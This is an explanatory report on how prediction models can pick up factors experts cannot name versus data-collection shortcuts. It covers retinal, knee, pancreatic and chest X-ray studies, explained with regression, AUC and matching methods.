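# Do Algorithms Find Causes That People Cannot Name, and When Should Their Decisions Be Trusted?

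## What it means for a model to use a factor that no one can name

Machine learning is a way of building programs that predict new cases from past ones without anyone writing the rules. Hospitals use such programs, called models, to estimate from a scan or a heart tracing who is likely to die. Courts use them to estimate which defendants will miss a hearing, and lenders use them to estimate who will default. Experts in these fields already predict such outcomes from known factors, which are variables they record, such as age, blood pressure, previous convictions or income. A model that takes in a whole image or record can also respond to an unnamed factor, which is a pattern in the input that changes the model's prediction and that no expert has identified or described. Some of these patterns are discoveries about disease or behaviour. Others are accidents of how people gathered the data,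 and researchers cannot tell the two apart by measuring the model's accuracy on that same data.

### How training picks up a pattern

A model holds a large set of numerical weights, which fix how much each part of the input counts towards the prediction. Training adjusts them. The training program runs past cases through the model, compares each prediction with the recorded answer, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It then repeats the round, often many thousands of times. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that minimise

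(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ )

where xᵢ is the input for case i, yᵢ the recorded answer, f_w(xᵢ) the prediction, and ℓ a penalty that grows with the gap between the last two. The expression has no term for whether a pattern makes medical sense or for where it came from, so any association that lowers the error tends to stay in. Where two patterns would both do the job, training often settles on the one that is easier to learn or less noisy, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

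In an invented example, a hospital trains a model on heart scans of 1,000 patients, of whom 150 died within a year. Faint scarring appears in 200 of the scans, and 60 of those patients died. Another 200 scans carry a small mark left by one particular scanner, and 60 of those patients also died, because that scanner is beside the emergency department and is used for the sickest patients. Of the remaining 600 patients, 30 died. The death rate is therefore 30% for patients with either sign and 5% for those with neither.

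Nothing in training favors the scarring over the scanner's mark, because both signs appear in the same number of patients and reduce the error by the same amount. But if a second hospital scans everyone on the machine that leaves the mark, the mark no longer distinguishes between patients there, while the scarring still identifies those at high risk. Real models do respond to such traces, even invisible ones. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) showed that image models grow more sensitive to file compression the more closely it correlates with the label.

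### Causes, markers, confounders and shortcuts

A cause is something that would change the outcome if an intervention changed it. A marker is correlated with the outcome and helps predict it, whether or not changing the marker would change anything. A confounder is a third variable that influences both a candidate factor and the outcome, which makes the two correlated. In the invented hospital, how ill patients were on arrival influenced both which scanner they went to and whether they died. The scanner mark is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the data at hand because of how the data were collected, but fails elsewhere.

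Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" loosely to mean the shortcut itself, which *Navigating Shortcuts* advises against. That survey also uses "shortcut" more broadly than this report does, including associations that exist in the world but are irrelevant to the task, such as the one between waterbirds and water backgrounds in photographs.

Statisticians use notation that distinguishes predicting from intervening. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of the outcome Y among cases where X is observed to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone set X to x for everybody. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates the difference with a barometer. Rain is likely when the needle reads low, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause rain.

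The two probabilities come apart, as *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) explains, because merely observing X leaves the common causes of X and Y uncontrolled. If Z is the only confounder, then

P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) · P(z | x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) · P(z)

and the whole difference sits in the last term. Observation takes Z as it occurs among people who have x, while intervention takes Z as it occurs in the whole population. In the hospital, P(death | mark) is 0.30. Stamping the mark on all 1,000 images would still leave 150 dead, so P(death | do(mark)) is 0.15, the same as the overall rate. A treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes to the outcome of a given person or group, is likewise a difference between two "do" quantities: the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it.

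P(death | scarring) is also 0.30, but we cannot calculate P(death | do(scarring)), the probability of death if an intervention caused the scarring, from the hospital's table. Scar tissue might disturb the heart's rhythm, in which case preventing it would save lives. Or an underlying disease might cause both the scarring and the death, in which case preventing the scarring alone would not help. Scarring predicts death in the second hospital in either case, so a factor can be genuine and predict deaths in more than one hospital even if doctors have no reason to try to remove it.

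C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation, predicts coronary heart disease but does not appear to cause it. In *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action*, Petroaie, Cosovanu and colleagues (2026) give a risk ratio for the disease of 1.33 for each standard deviation increase in measured protein. When a person's genes raise the protein, the ratio is 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). Comparing people by these genes is close to intervening on the protein, because later illness and habits cannot alter genes. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* describes two ways such an association can arise without the protein causing disease: a confounder may raise both the protein and the risk, or early heart disease may raise the protein. Petroaie and colleagues add that a high reading can still help doctors find people who benefit from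 statins.

### Three meanings of "cannot name"

Sometimes experts simply do not know the factor, although ordinary words would describe it. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half of them genuine and half written by paid workers who imagined a stay. Their model treated the word "Chicago" as a strong sign of a fake. In a small interview study, all twelve participants who saw examples with the telling words highlighted were confused about why those words pointed one way or the other. The likely reason is easy to state once someone has thought of it: people inventing a visit mention the city, where real guests mention specific places. (The pattern is also partly an accident of the sample. The word "Chicago" would be little use for judging reviews of hotels in Boston.)

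In other cases experts use the factor but cannot say what it is. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, showed 23 breast specialists 200 mammograms for half a second each and asked how likely they would be to recall the woman. The researchers scored each reader by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The median reader reached 0.81 on images that contained a cancer. On earlier images of women who later developed cancer, with no visible sign of it yet, the median was only 0.555, but 20 of the 23 readers did better than chance. In an earlier experiment with the same method, experts could tell abnormal images from normal ones but could only guess where the abnormality was.

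Researchers can narrow down a tacit factor like this even when no one can put it into words. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) filtered out the coarse structure of the images. Two of the four filter settings improved radiologists' performance on mammograms taken years before a cancer could be located, so some of what the radiologists respond to must lie in the fine texture.

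The hardest case is a factor that the model encodes but no word exists for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a chess program that taught itself by playing against itself. AlphaZero is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how it weighs its inputs even with full access to it. The researchers searched its internal numbers for patterns that separated the plans it chose from those it rejected, and kept the patterns that were better represented in its own games than in human ones. They found these patterns difficult to label without oversimplifying. They then showed four world-class grandmasters example positions with AlphaZero's continuations but no labels. The players had together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the examples, and they solved 24 of 51 new ones afterwards. This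 is some evidence that people can learn a concept they have no word for, though the sample was small and the researchers acknowledge that the exercise may partly have primed the players to look for odd moves.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for such patterns. They partly concede that a long enough description in existing words would do, but reply that a concept which needs a paragraph each time is awkward to discuss and hard to combine with others. A familiar label such as "sentiment" can also lead people to assume that the model's pattern matches their own concept. An informal experiment in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) shows how far the two can differ. The researchers trained an invented word to make a language model answer in one sentence, then asked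 the model for synonyms. One of its answers was "lack", which they call a "machine-only synonym" because it affects the model but seems to people barely related to one-sentence answers.

The reason a factor has no name matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a system. If nobody has noticed the factor, people may only need to look carefully to describe it in a sentence. If specialists already respond to it without putting it into words, the model may be adding consistency more than knowledge. If no word for it exists, a fluent description is suspect because it may describe something else.

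### Copying experts and learning from outcomes

Whether a model can find a factor unknown to experts depends heavily on what counts as the right answer in its training data. Lai and colleagues distinguish two modes, emulating and discovering. In emulating, the model learns to reproduce human judgement from answers that people supply, such as labels for the objects in photographs. In discovering, the answers come from actual events, such as whether a defendant committed a crime while on bail or whether the writer of a review had stayed at the hotel. They treat the two modes as ends of a continuum, because a novice may learn many new things from a model that emulates specialists.

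Training a model to reproduce human judgments limits its ability to find factors that people miss. If radiologists overlook a trace of scarring, their labels do not reflect it, and a model that responds to it gains nothing in training. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* gives the rule of thumb that a model will never be better than the answers in its training data, except that it may not reproduce rare and erratic mistakes. It does reproduce systematic mistakes. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* makes the same point about depression, where a model trained on clinicians' diagnoses adopts their interpretation of the symptoms and gives less weight to what patients report. Some developers want a model to reproduce clinicians' judgments. The models in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* learned to do this,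 and raters in a blinded comparison scored their diagnostic suggestions about as highly as the clinicians' own decisions.

A model that copies many experts can beat every one of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with simulated experts writing about a fictional world. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right, yet a model trained on the writings of 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly, because their errors were independent and cancelled out. A model can also draw on whichever expert knows the subject of a question, or combine facts that different experts hold separately. All of these methods recombine what some expert already knew. Averaging does not correct an error that all the experts share or add a factor that they all overlook.

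Training on outcomes removes that restriction. One network learned to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients reported. Its training data came from 2,877 people, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. *Assessing Pain Research* reports that the network improved on traditional measures by 61%. In the hotel study, two models classified 86% and 91% of reviews correctly, compared with about 60% for people given a short tutorial. However, training on outcomes also allows a model to use the scanner mark. Disagreeing with doctors counts as an error for a model trained to emulate them, but a model trained on outcomes may disagree because it has found either something doctors missed or a shortcut.

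### Four measures of performance

The invented hospital also helps explain the figures that developers publish. Suppose the model assigns a 30% risk to anyone with either sign and a 5% risk to everyone else, and the hospital flags the 30% group. That group has 400 people, and 120 of them died.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 120 of 400, or 30%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags: 120 of 150, or 80%. The AUC is calculated by pairing each patient who died with each who survived. It is the share of pairs in which the patient who died has the higher score, with each tie counted as half. The 150 patients who died and the 850 who survived make 127,500 pairs. The patient who died has the higher score in 68,400 of them and the scores tie in 50,700, so the AUC is 93,750 out of 127,500, or 0.74. Calibration is the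 agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. In the example from *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk should die. Calibration is perfect here because 30% of the first group and 5% of the second died, as predicted.

We can compare this model with one that uses only the scarring. In this example, the second hospital also has 1,000 patients. Of the 200 with scarring, 60 die, as do 40 of the other 800. Testing the finished models there is an external validation, which means a test on data from places or periods not used to build them.

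| Hospital and model | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, scarring and scanner mark | 30% | 80% | 0.74 |
| First hospital, scarring only | 30% | 40% | 0.62 |
| Second hospital, scarring and scanner mark | 10% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Second hospital, scarring only | 30% | 60% | 0.72 |

A developer who looked only at the first hospital would pick the model that is useless in the second, where it flags everybody and predicts a 30% risk for a population in which 10% die. The better model also needs correcting after the move. Among patients without scarring, 11% die in the first hospital but only 5% in the second, so the model still ranks patients correctly, but its lower risk estimate is more than double the actual rate.

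None of the four measures is enough alone. If deaths were a tenth as common and the model ranked patients just as well, its AUC would stay at 0.74, but fewer than 4% of the people it flagged would die. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, although no patient would then seem to need treatment. They argue that no AUC value shows that a model is useful, because usefulness depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. For a model of ovarian tumours, they cite a common threshold of 10% risk for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

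### The questions to ask, in order

A person judging a system that may rely on an unnamed factor has seven questions to settle, and their order matters. If a signal is absent at another hospital, there is little point in naming it or debating whether to trust it without an explanation.

1. Does the signal exist? The model has to predict better than the known factors do, on cases it did not train on.
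2. Does the signal come from the world, or from how somebody collected the data?
3. Can anyone turn it into a statement that others can test? A post hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output made afterwards by a separate method, may suggest one, but it may not match what the model computed.
4. Does the decision need a cause, or will a marker do? Choosing whom to examine more closely is a different matter from choosing what to treat.
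5. If the factor stays unnamed, is accuracy enough? The alternative is an interpretable model, one simple enough in form for a person to read how each input affects the prediction. The philosopher Alex John London has argued that medicine often acts on incomplete causal knowledge anyway.
6. What does human review add? A reviewer can override the model, that is, depart from its recommendation, but may have no way of checking a pattern that people cannot see.
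7. For which people, in which places and for how long may the system be used, and what result would stop its use?

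## Showing that the model has found something experts do not use

A model can predict an outcome well without finding anything new, because the known factors may predict it just as well. Researchers therefore check whether a model trained on outcomes predicts better than the known factors do, and whether experts who see the same input predict as well as the model.

### The added-value regression

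Researchers split the people in their data into two groups, train the model on one and hold back the other. Each person's records must all stay in the same group. A model with millions of weights can partly memorise its training cases, so its scores for those people would look more accurate than its scores for new people. The trained model then gives each held-back person a score, s.

The next step uses regression, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of several variables that best fits an outcome. Researchers fit two regressions to the held-back people. If p is the probability of a yes-or-no outcome such as death, and k₁ to k_m are the known factors, the two are

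log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁k₁ + … + β_m k_m

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁k₁ + … + β_m k_m + γs

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, a rescaling that keeps p between 0 and 1. The coefficient γ is the change in the log odds for each extra unit of score among people with the same known factors. If γ is zero, the score adds nothing to the weighted sum. If the confidence interval for γ excludes zero, chance is unlikely to explain the score's contribution.

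In a very large sample, even a trivial γ will differ detectably from zero, so researchers also measure how much the score improves prediction, usually as the difference in AUC between the two regressions. The second regression has an extra weight to adjust, so it will fit the data it was fitted to slightly better even if the score is pure noise. It is therefore safer to fit both regressions on some of the held-back people and measure the improvement on the rest.

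A model's accuracy can look less impressive when compared with that of known risk factors. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that predicts heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events within five years from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.66 for age alone and 0.72 for SCORE, a European risk calculator that uses known factors. The team also trained a model that estimated age from the same photographs with an average error of 3.26 years, so much of the event model's accuracy may come from detecting age. The event model could still be useful where nobody has recorded the known factors. In one American heart registry, fewer than 30% of patients had the data needed to calculate a ten-year risk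 score.

### What a non-zero coefficient shows

A non-zero γ shows that, among these people, the score helps predict the outcome beyond what the recorded factors predict when combined in this way. An unnamed factor is only one possible explanation.

Another explanation is that nobody recorded a known factor. If a dataset has no column for smoking, the output of a model that responds to smoking's effects on blood vessels will have a positive coefficient, even though doctors already know that smoking matters. Poor measurement has the same effect. A single blood pressure reading is a noisy measure of a patient's usual pressure, while the vessels of the eye may reflect years of it. Researchers can address this by recording the missing factor, or measuring it properly, and fitting the regressions again.

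The gain can also come from combining known factors better. Suppose a group of patients divides into four equal parts by age and blood pressure, and only the combination of old age and high blood pressure is dangerous. The table compares the death rates with the best fit from a simple weighted sum of the two factors. To keep the numbers easy, the sum predicts the probability of death directly.

| Patients | Actual death rate | Best weighted sum |
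|---|---|---|
| Younger, normal pressure | 10% | 5% |
| Younger, high pressure | 10% | 15% |
| Older, normal pressure | 10% | 15% |
| Older, high pressure | 30% | 25% |

If the model's scores equaled the actual rates, their coefficient in the second regression would be 1 and the coefficients for age and blood pressure would drop to zero, even though the model uses only age and blood pressure. Adding a term for patients who are both older and hypertensive would eliminate the gain. With dozens of known factors, nobody can list every combination by hand, so the fairer baseline is a second machine-learning model trained only on the known factors.

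A shortcut such as the invented hospital's scanner mark would also produce a non-zero coefficient, since it is not among the known factors. The coefficient therefore does not show whether the model has found a cause or a mere marker. A coefficient of zero also does not prove that the model uses only familiar factors, since the model may respond to a pattern nobody has described that happens to carry the same information as age.

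### Sex in photographs of the retina

The best-known demonstration is predicting a patient's sex, which no doctor needs to do. Poplin and colleagues also trained their network to tell men from women, using retinal photographs of 284,335 patients from UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. The AUC was 0.97 both on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank and on 999 from EyePACS. Sex suits a demonstration because the records are reliable and because ophthalmologists had no established way of reading it from a retina, so a regression has little to adjust for.

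*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) reports a test that Poplin's team did not run. Twenty-six ophthalmologists looked at pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and picked the one they thought was the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The share correct in a paired test is equivalent to an AUC, so they scored about 0.52, compared with the network's 0.97.

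Later networks confirmed the signal, though less strongly. The network in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) classified 82.9% of UK Biobank photographs correctly. The model in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs* reached an AUC of 0.93 on UK Biobank, but its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre. The retina does differ between the sexes in some way, but part of the networks' advantage depends on whose photographs they classify.

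Features that people can measure explain some of the model's ability to predict sex from photographs of the retina. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a regression reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults using the angles of the vessels, the shape and position of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the colour around the disc. Delavari and colleagues object that this work tested about 40 measurements on a single dataset without correcting for the number of tests, which makes false positives more likely.

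Dieck and colleagues looked for features by covering parts of each photograph with grey squares and recording how the network's output changed. The area around the optic disc mattered strongly in 80% of the 120 photographs they examined, so they studied the angles between the vessels there. They also tested whether the network was detecting a faint mosaic in the retina, which might arise because in most women each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so no mosaic, but the network still classified 33 of 36 of them as female.

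Teaching people these features has had mixed results. Dieck's team put a tutorial on vessel angles online, followed by 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else.

Delavari and colleagues took a more systematic approach, using images of what their own network responded to to list 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in a further 400. Men's vessels were longer in total, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of the upper quadrant on the temple side. The area around the optic disc was darker in men. After about 15 minutes of training on such features, the ophthalmologists' score rose from 51.6% to 65.9%. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs reached 66.2%.

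The network that these ideas came from was trained on only 3,306 photographs, and it had an AUC of 0.73 on test photographs from the Vancouver hospital that supplied part of its training set. People therefore learned to do most of what this small network could do, but they were still far below 0.97. The confirmed differences were also small. The gap between the sexes in the number of vessel branches fell from 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs to 0.27 in the next 400.

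Researchers do not agree on the direction of every difference between men's and women's eyes. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, made a model more likely to classify an eye as male. Earlier work had suggested the opposite. A panel of experts proposed that the result might be due to differences in eye length or pigmentation between the men and women in that dataset. The retinal case is strong evidence that a signal can exist without experts knowing of it, but weaker evidence about what the signal is.

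### Pain in knee X-rays

For knee pain, the model had to beat a measure that doctors already used. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, by its visible signs on an X-ray. These grades do not explain why some groups of patients report more pain than others with the same grade. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained the network mentioned earlier on patients' pain scores for each knee. Their data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had the disease or were at high risk of it. They tested the network on 11,320 observations from 1,295 people outside the training group.

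As *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes, they defined the disparity in pain as a regression coefficient:

pain = a + b · group + c · severity

Here "group" is 0 or 1, and b is the average difference in pain between people in two racial or socioeconomic groups who have the same knee severity score. The score can be the radiologists' grade or the network's prediction, and b shrinks as the score accounts for more of the difference. In an invented example, one group reports 10 points more pain than the other. If b is 9 with the radiologists' grade and 5 with the network's prediction, the grade accounts for a tenth of the gap and the prediction for half. *Assessing Pain Research* reports that in the actual study, the network accounted for about five times as much of the racial gap as traditional measures did.

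This suggests that the X-rays contain signs related to pain that the usual grades leave out, and that the omission matters more for some patients than for others. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the study as unusual because the researchers built the algorithm to remedy a health disparity, whereas most of the debate has been about algorithms that make disparities worse.

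This result is weaker evidence that radiologists cannot see the signs. A grade describes structural damage, and the radiologists who assigned the grades were not trying to predict pain. A network might also predict pain better by weighting the same visible features differently, so a fair comparison should include the individual features that radiologists recorded as well as their summary grade. And since models can predict a patient's race from X-rays, a score could shrink b partly by encoding race. A score that reflects something in the knee should also predict pain among patients of the same race.

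### Pancreatic cancer on scans read as normal

REDMOD, a model from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had a harder task. Doctors usually find pancreatic cancer too late to cure it, partly because early disease forms no visible mass. In *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, published in the journal *Gut* in April 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues used CT scans taken from 219 people between three and 36 months before they were diagnosed. Radiologists had originally found nothing suspicious in these scans. The comparison group was 1,243 people who had not developed the cancer up to three years later.

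The program outlines the pancreas and calculates 40 numbers from it, most of which describe texture at several scales. A set of classifiers then combines the numbers into a risk score. Each number has an exact formula, but a radiologist who knows the formula does not thereby know what has changed in the tissue. The researchers trained the model on 156 of the future patients and 813 controls, then tested it on the other 63 patients and 430 controls. The AUC was 0.82. For half of the cancers it detected, the scan was taken at least 475 days before diagnosis.

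Two abdominal radiologists read the same scans without the model's help. The table includes specificity, the share of people without the disease whom a test does not flag. The model's specificity comes from GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*, and the radiologists' comes from Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*.

| Measure | REDMOD | Radiologists |
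|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all scans | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Sensitivity, scans more than two years before diagnosis | 68.0% | 23.0% |
| Specificity | 81.1% | 92.2% |

The model flagged 73% of future patients and the radiologists flagged 38.9%, but the model also flagged 19% of healthy people, compared with 8% for the radiologists. Flagging more people catches more cancers. But if the radiologists had picked extra scans at random until they too were flagging 19% of healthy people, their sensitivity would have risen only to about 46%, so a looser threshold alone is unlikely to explain the model's lead. A radiologist's flag was still slightly stronger evidence, since the radiologists flagged future patients 5.0 times as often as healthy people, and the model did so 3.9 times as often.

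Live Science reports that doctors had signed off all of the scans as normal, so the original reports could not distinguish future patients from controls. Anything that ranks the two groups better than chance therefore adds information to those reports, much as a non-zero γ would. However, using only these scans also excluded every early cancer that a radiologist had spotted the first time. Because the 38.9% detection rate covers only cases that other radiologists had missed, it understates how many early cancers radiologists find in general. It is also well above the 8% of healthy people whom the same readers flagged, so people can see part of the signal when they look for it.

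### How a comparison with experts can overstate the gain

Many studies give experts only an image. A radiologist at work usually also has the patient's history, earlier scans and the reason for the request. An image-only comparison is a fair way to find out what the image contains, but a model that outperforms experts in one may add little when they have their usual information.

The most careful recent comparisons have tested models and radiologists on the same cases, and the gaps are often modest. In *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer*, 68 radiologists read contrast-enhanced CT scans of 391 patients, 144 of whom had confirmed cancer. The AUC was 0.92 for the model and 0.88 for the radiologists. A 2026 study by Yamaguchi and colleagues found a wider gap for tumours under 20 mm, with sensitivities of 98% for the model and 82.6% for radiologists working without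 it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The cut-offs differed here too, since AuntMinnie's *AI models match physicians in pancreatic cancer detection on CT* reports that the models had lower specificity than the readers.

*Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer* describes a 2023 model that worked from scans taken without contrast dye. It outperformed radiologists even when they had scans with the dye, which makes tumours easier to see. A lack of information therefore cannot explain why the radiologists did worse. But the model may respond more consistently to signs that radiologists know and sometimes overlook, so the result does not show that it uses a factor they cannot name.

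Retrospective selection can also exaggerate results. When researchers start with people known to have the disease and then look for healthy people to compare them with, the two groups can easily differ in other ways. The REDMOD team matched its groups by age, sex and scan date, yet the future patients averaged 69 years old and the controls 64, according to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher. Ageing also changes the pancreas, so some of the texture signal could reflect age. To find out, researchers could run a regression that includes age, recent diabetes and weight loss alongside the score, because comparing the model with radiologists cannot settle the question.

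Selection also inflates the positive predictive value. It was about 36% in the REDMOD test set, where future patients made up 13% of the people scanned, but would be below 4% if they made up 1%. A prospective trial avoids choosing people by their outcome. The Mayo Clinic has designed one, AI-PACED, which enrols people whose newly diagnosed diabetes puts them at raised risk and follows them to see who develops the disease.

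Results also look too good when the test data have influenced the model. Even if nobody trains on the test cases, this can happen when, for example, developers try several versions and report the best one, or choose the cut-off after seeing the test results. Delavari and colleagues guarded against this by using new photographs at each stage. Performance often drops in the first large outside test. *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection* reports that an earlier model by Mukherjee's group for the same task had an AUC of 0.98 on a study population of 155 future patients and 265 controls. REDMOD, which used more patients and outlined the pancreas automatically instead of manually, reached 0.82. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the drop to any single cause.

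REDMOD's own outside tests used two groups, of 539 and 80 people, none of whom had pancreatic cancer. The model left most of them unflagged, with specificities of 81.3% and 87.5%, but these tests could not show how many cancers it would catch elsewhere. The estimate that it detects 73% of cancers comes from 46 detections among 63 patients, which is compatible with a true rate of about 61% to 82%.

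## Checking whether the signal comes from the world or from how the data were collected

A shortcut can help a model predict better than both the known factors and the experts, because a held-back test set usually comes from the same hospitals as the training data, so the shortcut works there too. Researchers look for shortcuts with several tests, each of which misses some. They test the model in other places, compare patients whose images came from the same machines and departments, remove parts of the input, or check whether the data also predict things they should not.

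### How shortcuts arise

Ordinary hospital work leaves many traces in images that are correlated with disease. Staff bring portable X-ray machines to patients who are too ill to travel, and usually take the images from front to back instead of back to front. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* compared the two views in 112,104 chest X-rays. The odds of a recorded consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, were more than three times as high in the front-to-back images. This is probably partly because those patients were sicker and partly because of the geometry of the image. Whatever the cause, a model could improve its predictions by responding to the view.

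These traces can be strong enough to identify where an X-ray was taken. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. A neural network trained to recognise the source was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but other parts of the image were also enough to identify the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

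Knowing the hospital helps a great deal in predicting pneumonia, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH images were. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined test set. AUC is calculated by comparing each patient who has pneumonia with each patient who doesn't, and in roughly three quarters of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from the NIH.

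A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set. Within each hospital, where recognising which hospital an X-ray came from is no help, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It reached 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

To confirm that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech's team built five artificial datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

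| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC, new patients from both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the model looked at home and the worse it did in Indiana.

Using data from a single hospital does not solve the problem. Another network identified, without error, whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, so air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

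### Testing the model in other places

External validation exposes a shortcut only if the new hospital collects its data differently. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee used external validation to examine models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They built a model representative of dozens of published ones and tested hundreds of variations of it on thousands of images, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their first training set mixed X-rays from several hospital systems with images cropped from figures in publications, so a drop in accuracy on outside data was unsurprising. Their second came from a single region, which many researchers had thought safer. The team's department at the University of Washington, the Allen School (2021), reported that models trained on this set showed a similar drop.

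An external test can miss a shortcut if it includes too few people with the disease. Indiana had 3,807 X-rays but only 39 cases of pneumonia. A model trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.756 in Indiana, but the confidence interval for the Indiana figure ran from 0.674 to 0.838, so Zech and colleagues could not tell whether the model really performed worse in Indiana. Its drop to 0.717 at the NIH, which had far more cases, was clear.

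External validation also misses shortcuts that hospitals share. Doctors at different hospitals treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model that detects drains will therefore seem to detect collapsed lungs at any hospital, yet it may miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Removing treated patients from the test set can reveal the problem. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large public datasets after the researchers excluded images with drains. Because hospitals can share shortcuts, finding the same link between a factor and a disease at many hospitals is at best partial evidence that the factor causes the disease.

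A drop in accuracy does not prove a shortcut either. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility. Differences like these can lower a model's accuracy, or occasionally raise it, even if the model responds only to the lungs.

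### Matching on how the data were collected

Researchers can use matching to look for a shortcut within the original data. They compare each person who has the outcome with people who do not but whose data were collected in the same way. In the invented hospital, a model that uses only the scanner mark and a model that uses only scarring both have an AUC of 0.62 across all 1,000 patients. When patients are compared only with others from the same scanner, the mark cannot separate them, so the scanner-mark model's AUC drops to 0.50. The scarring model has an AUC of 0.73 among the 800 patients from the other scanners.

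In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) applied this check to a model trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. The image features that predicted fractures also predicted the scanner model perfectly and, less accurately, whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). They then tested how well the fracture model distinguished all 207 fracture images in the test set from sets of non-fracture images chosen in different ways.

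| How the researchers chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
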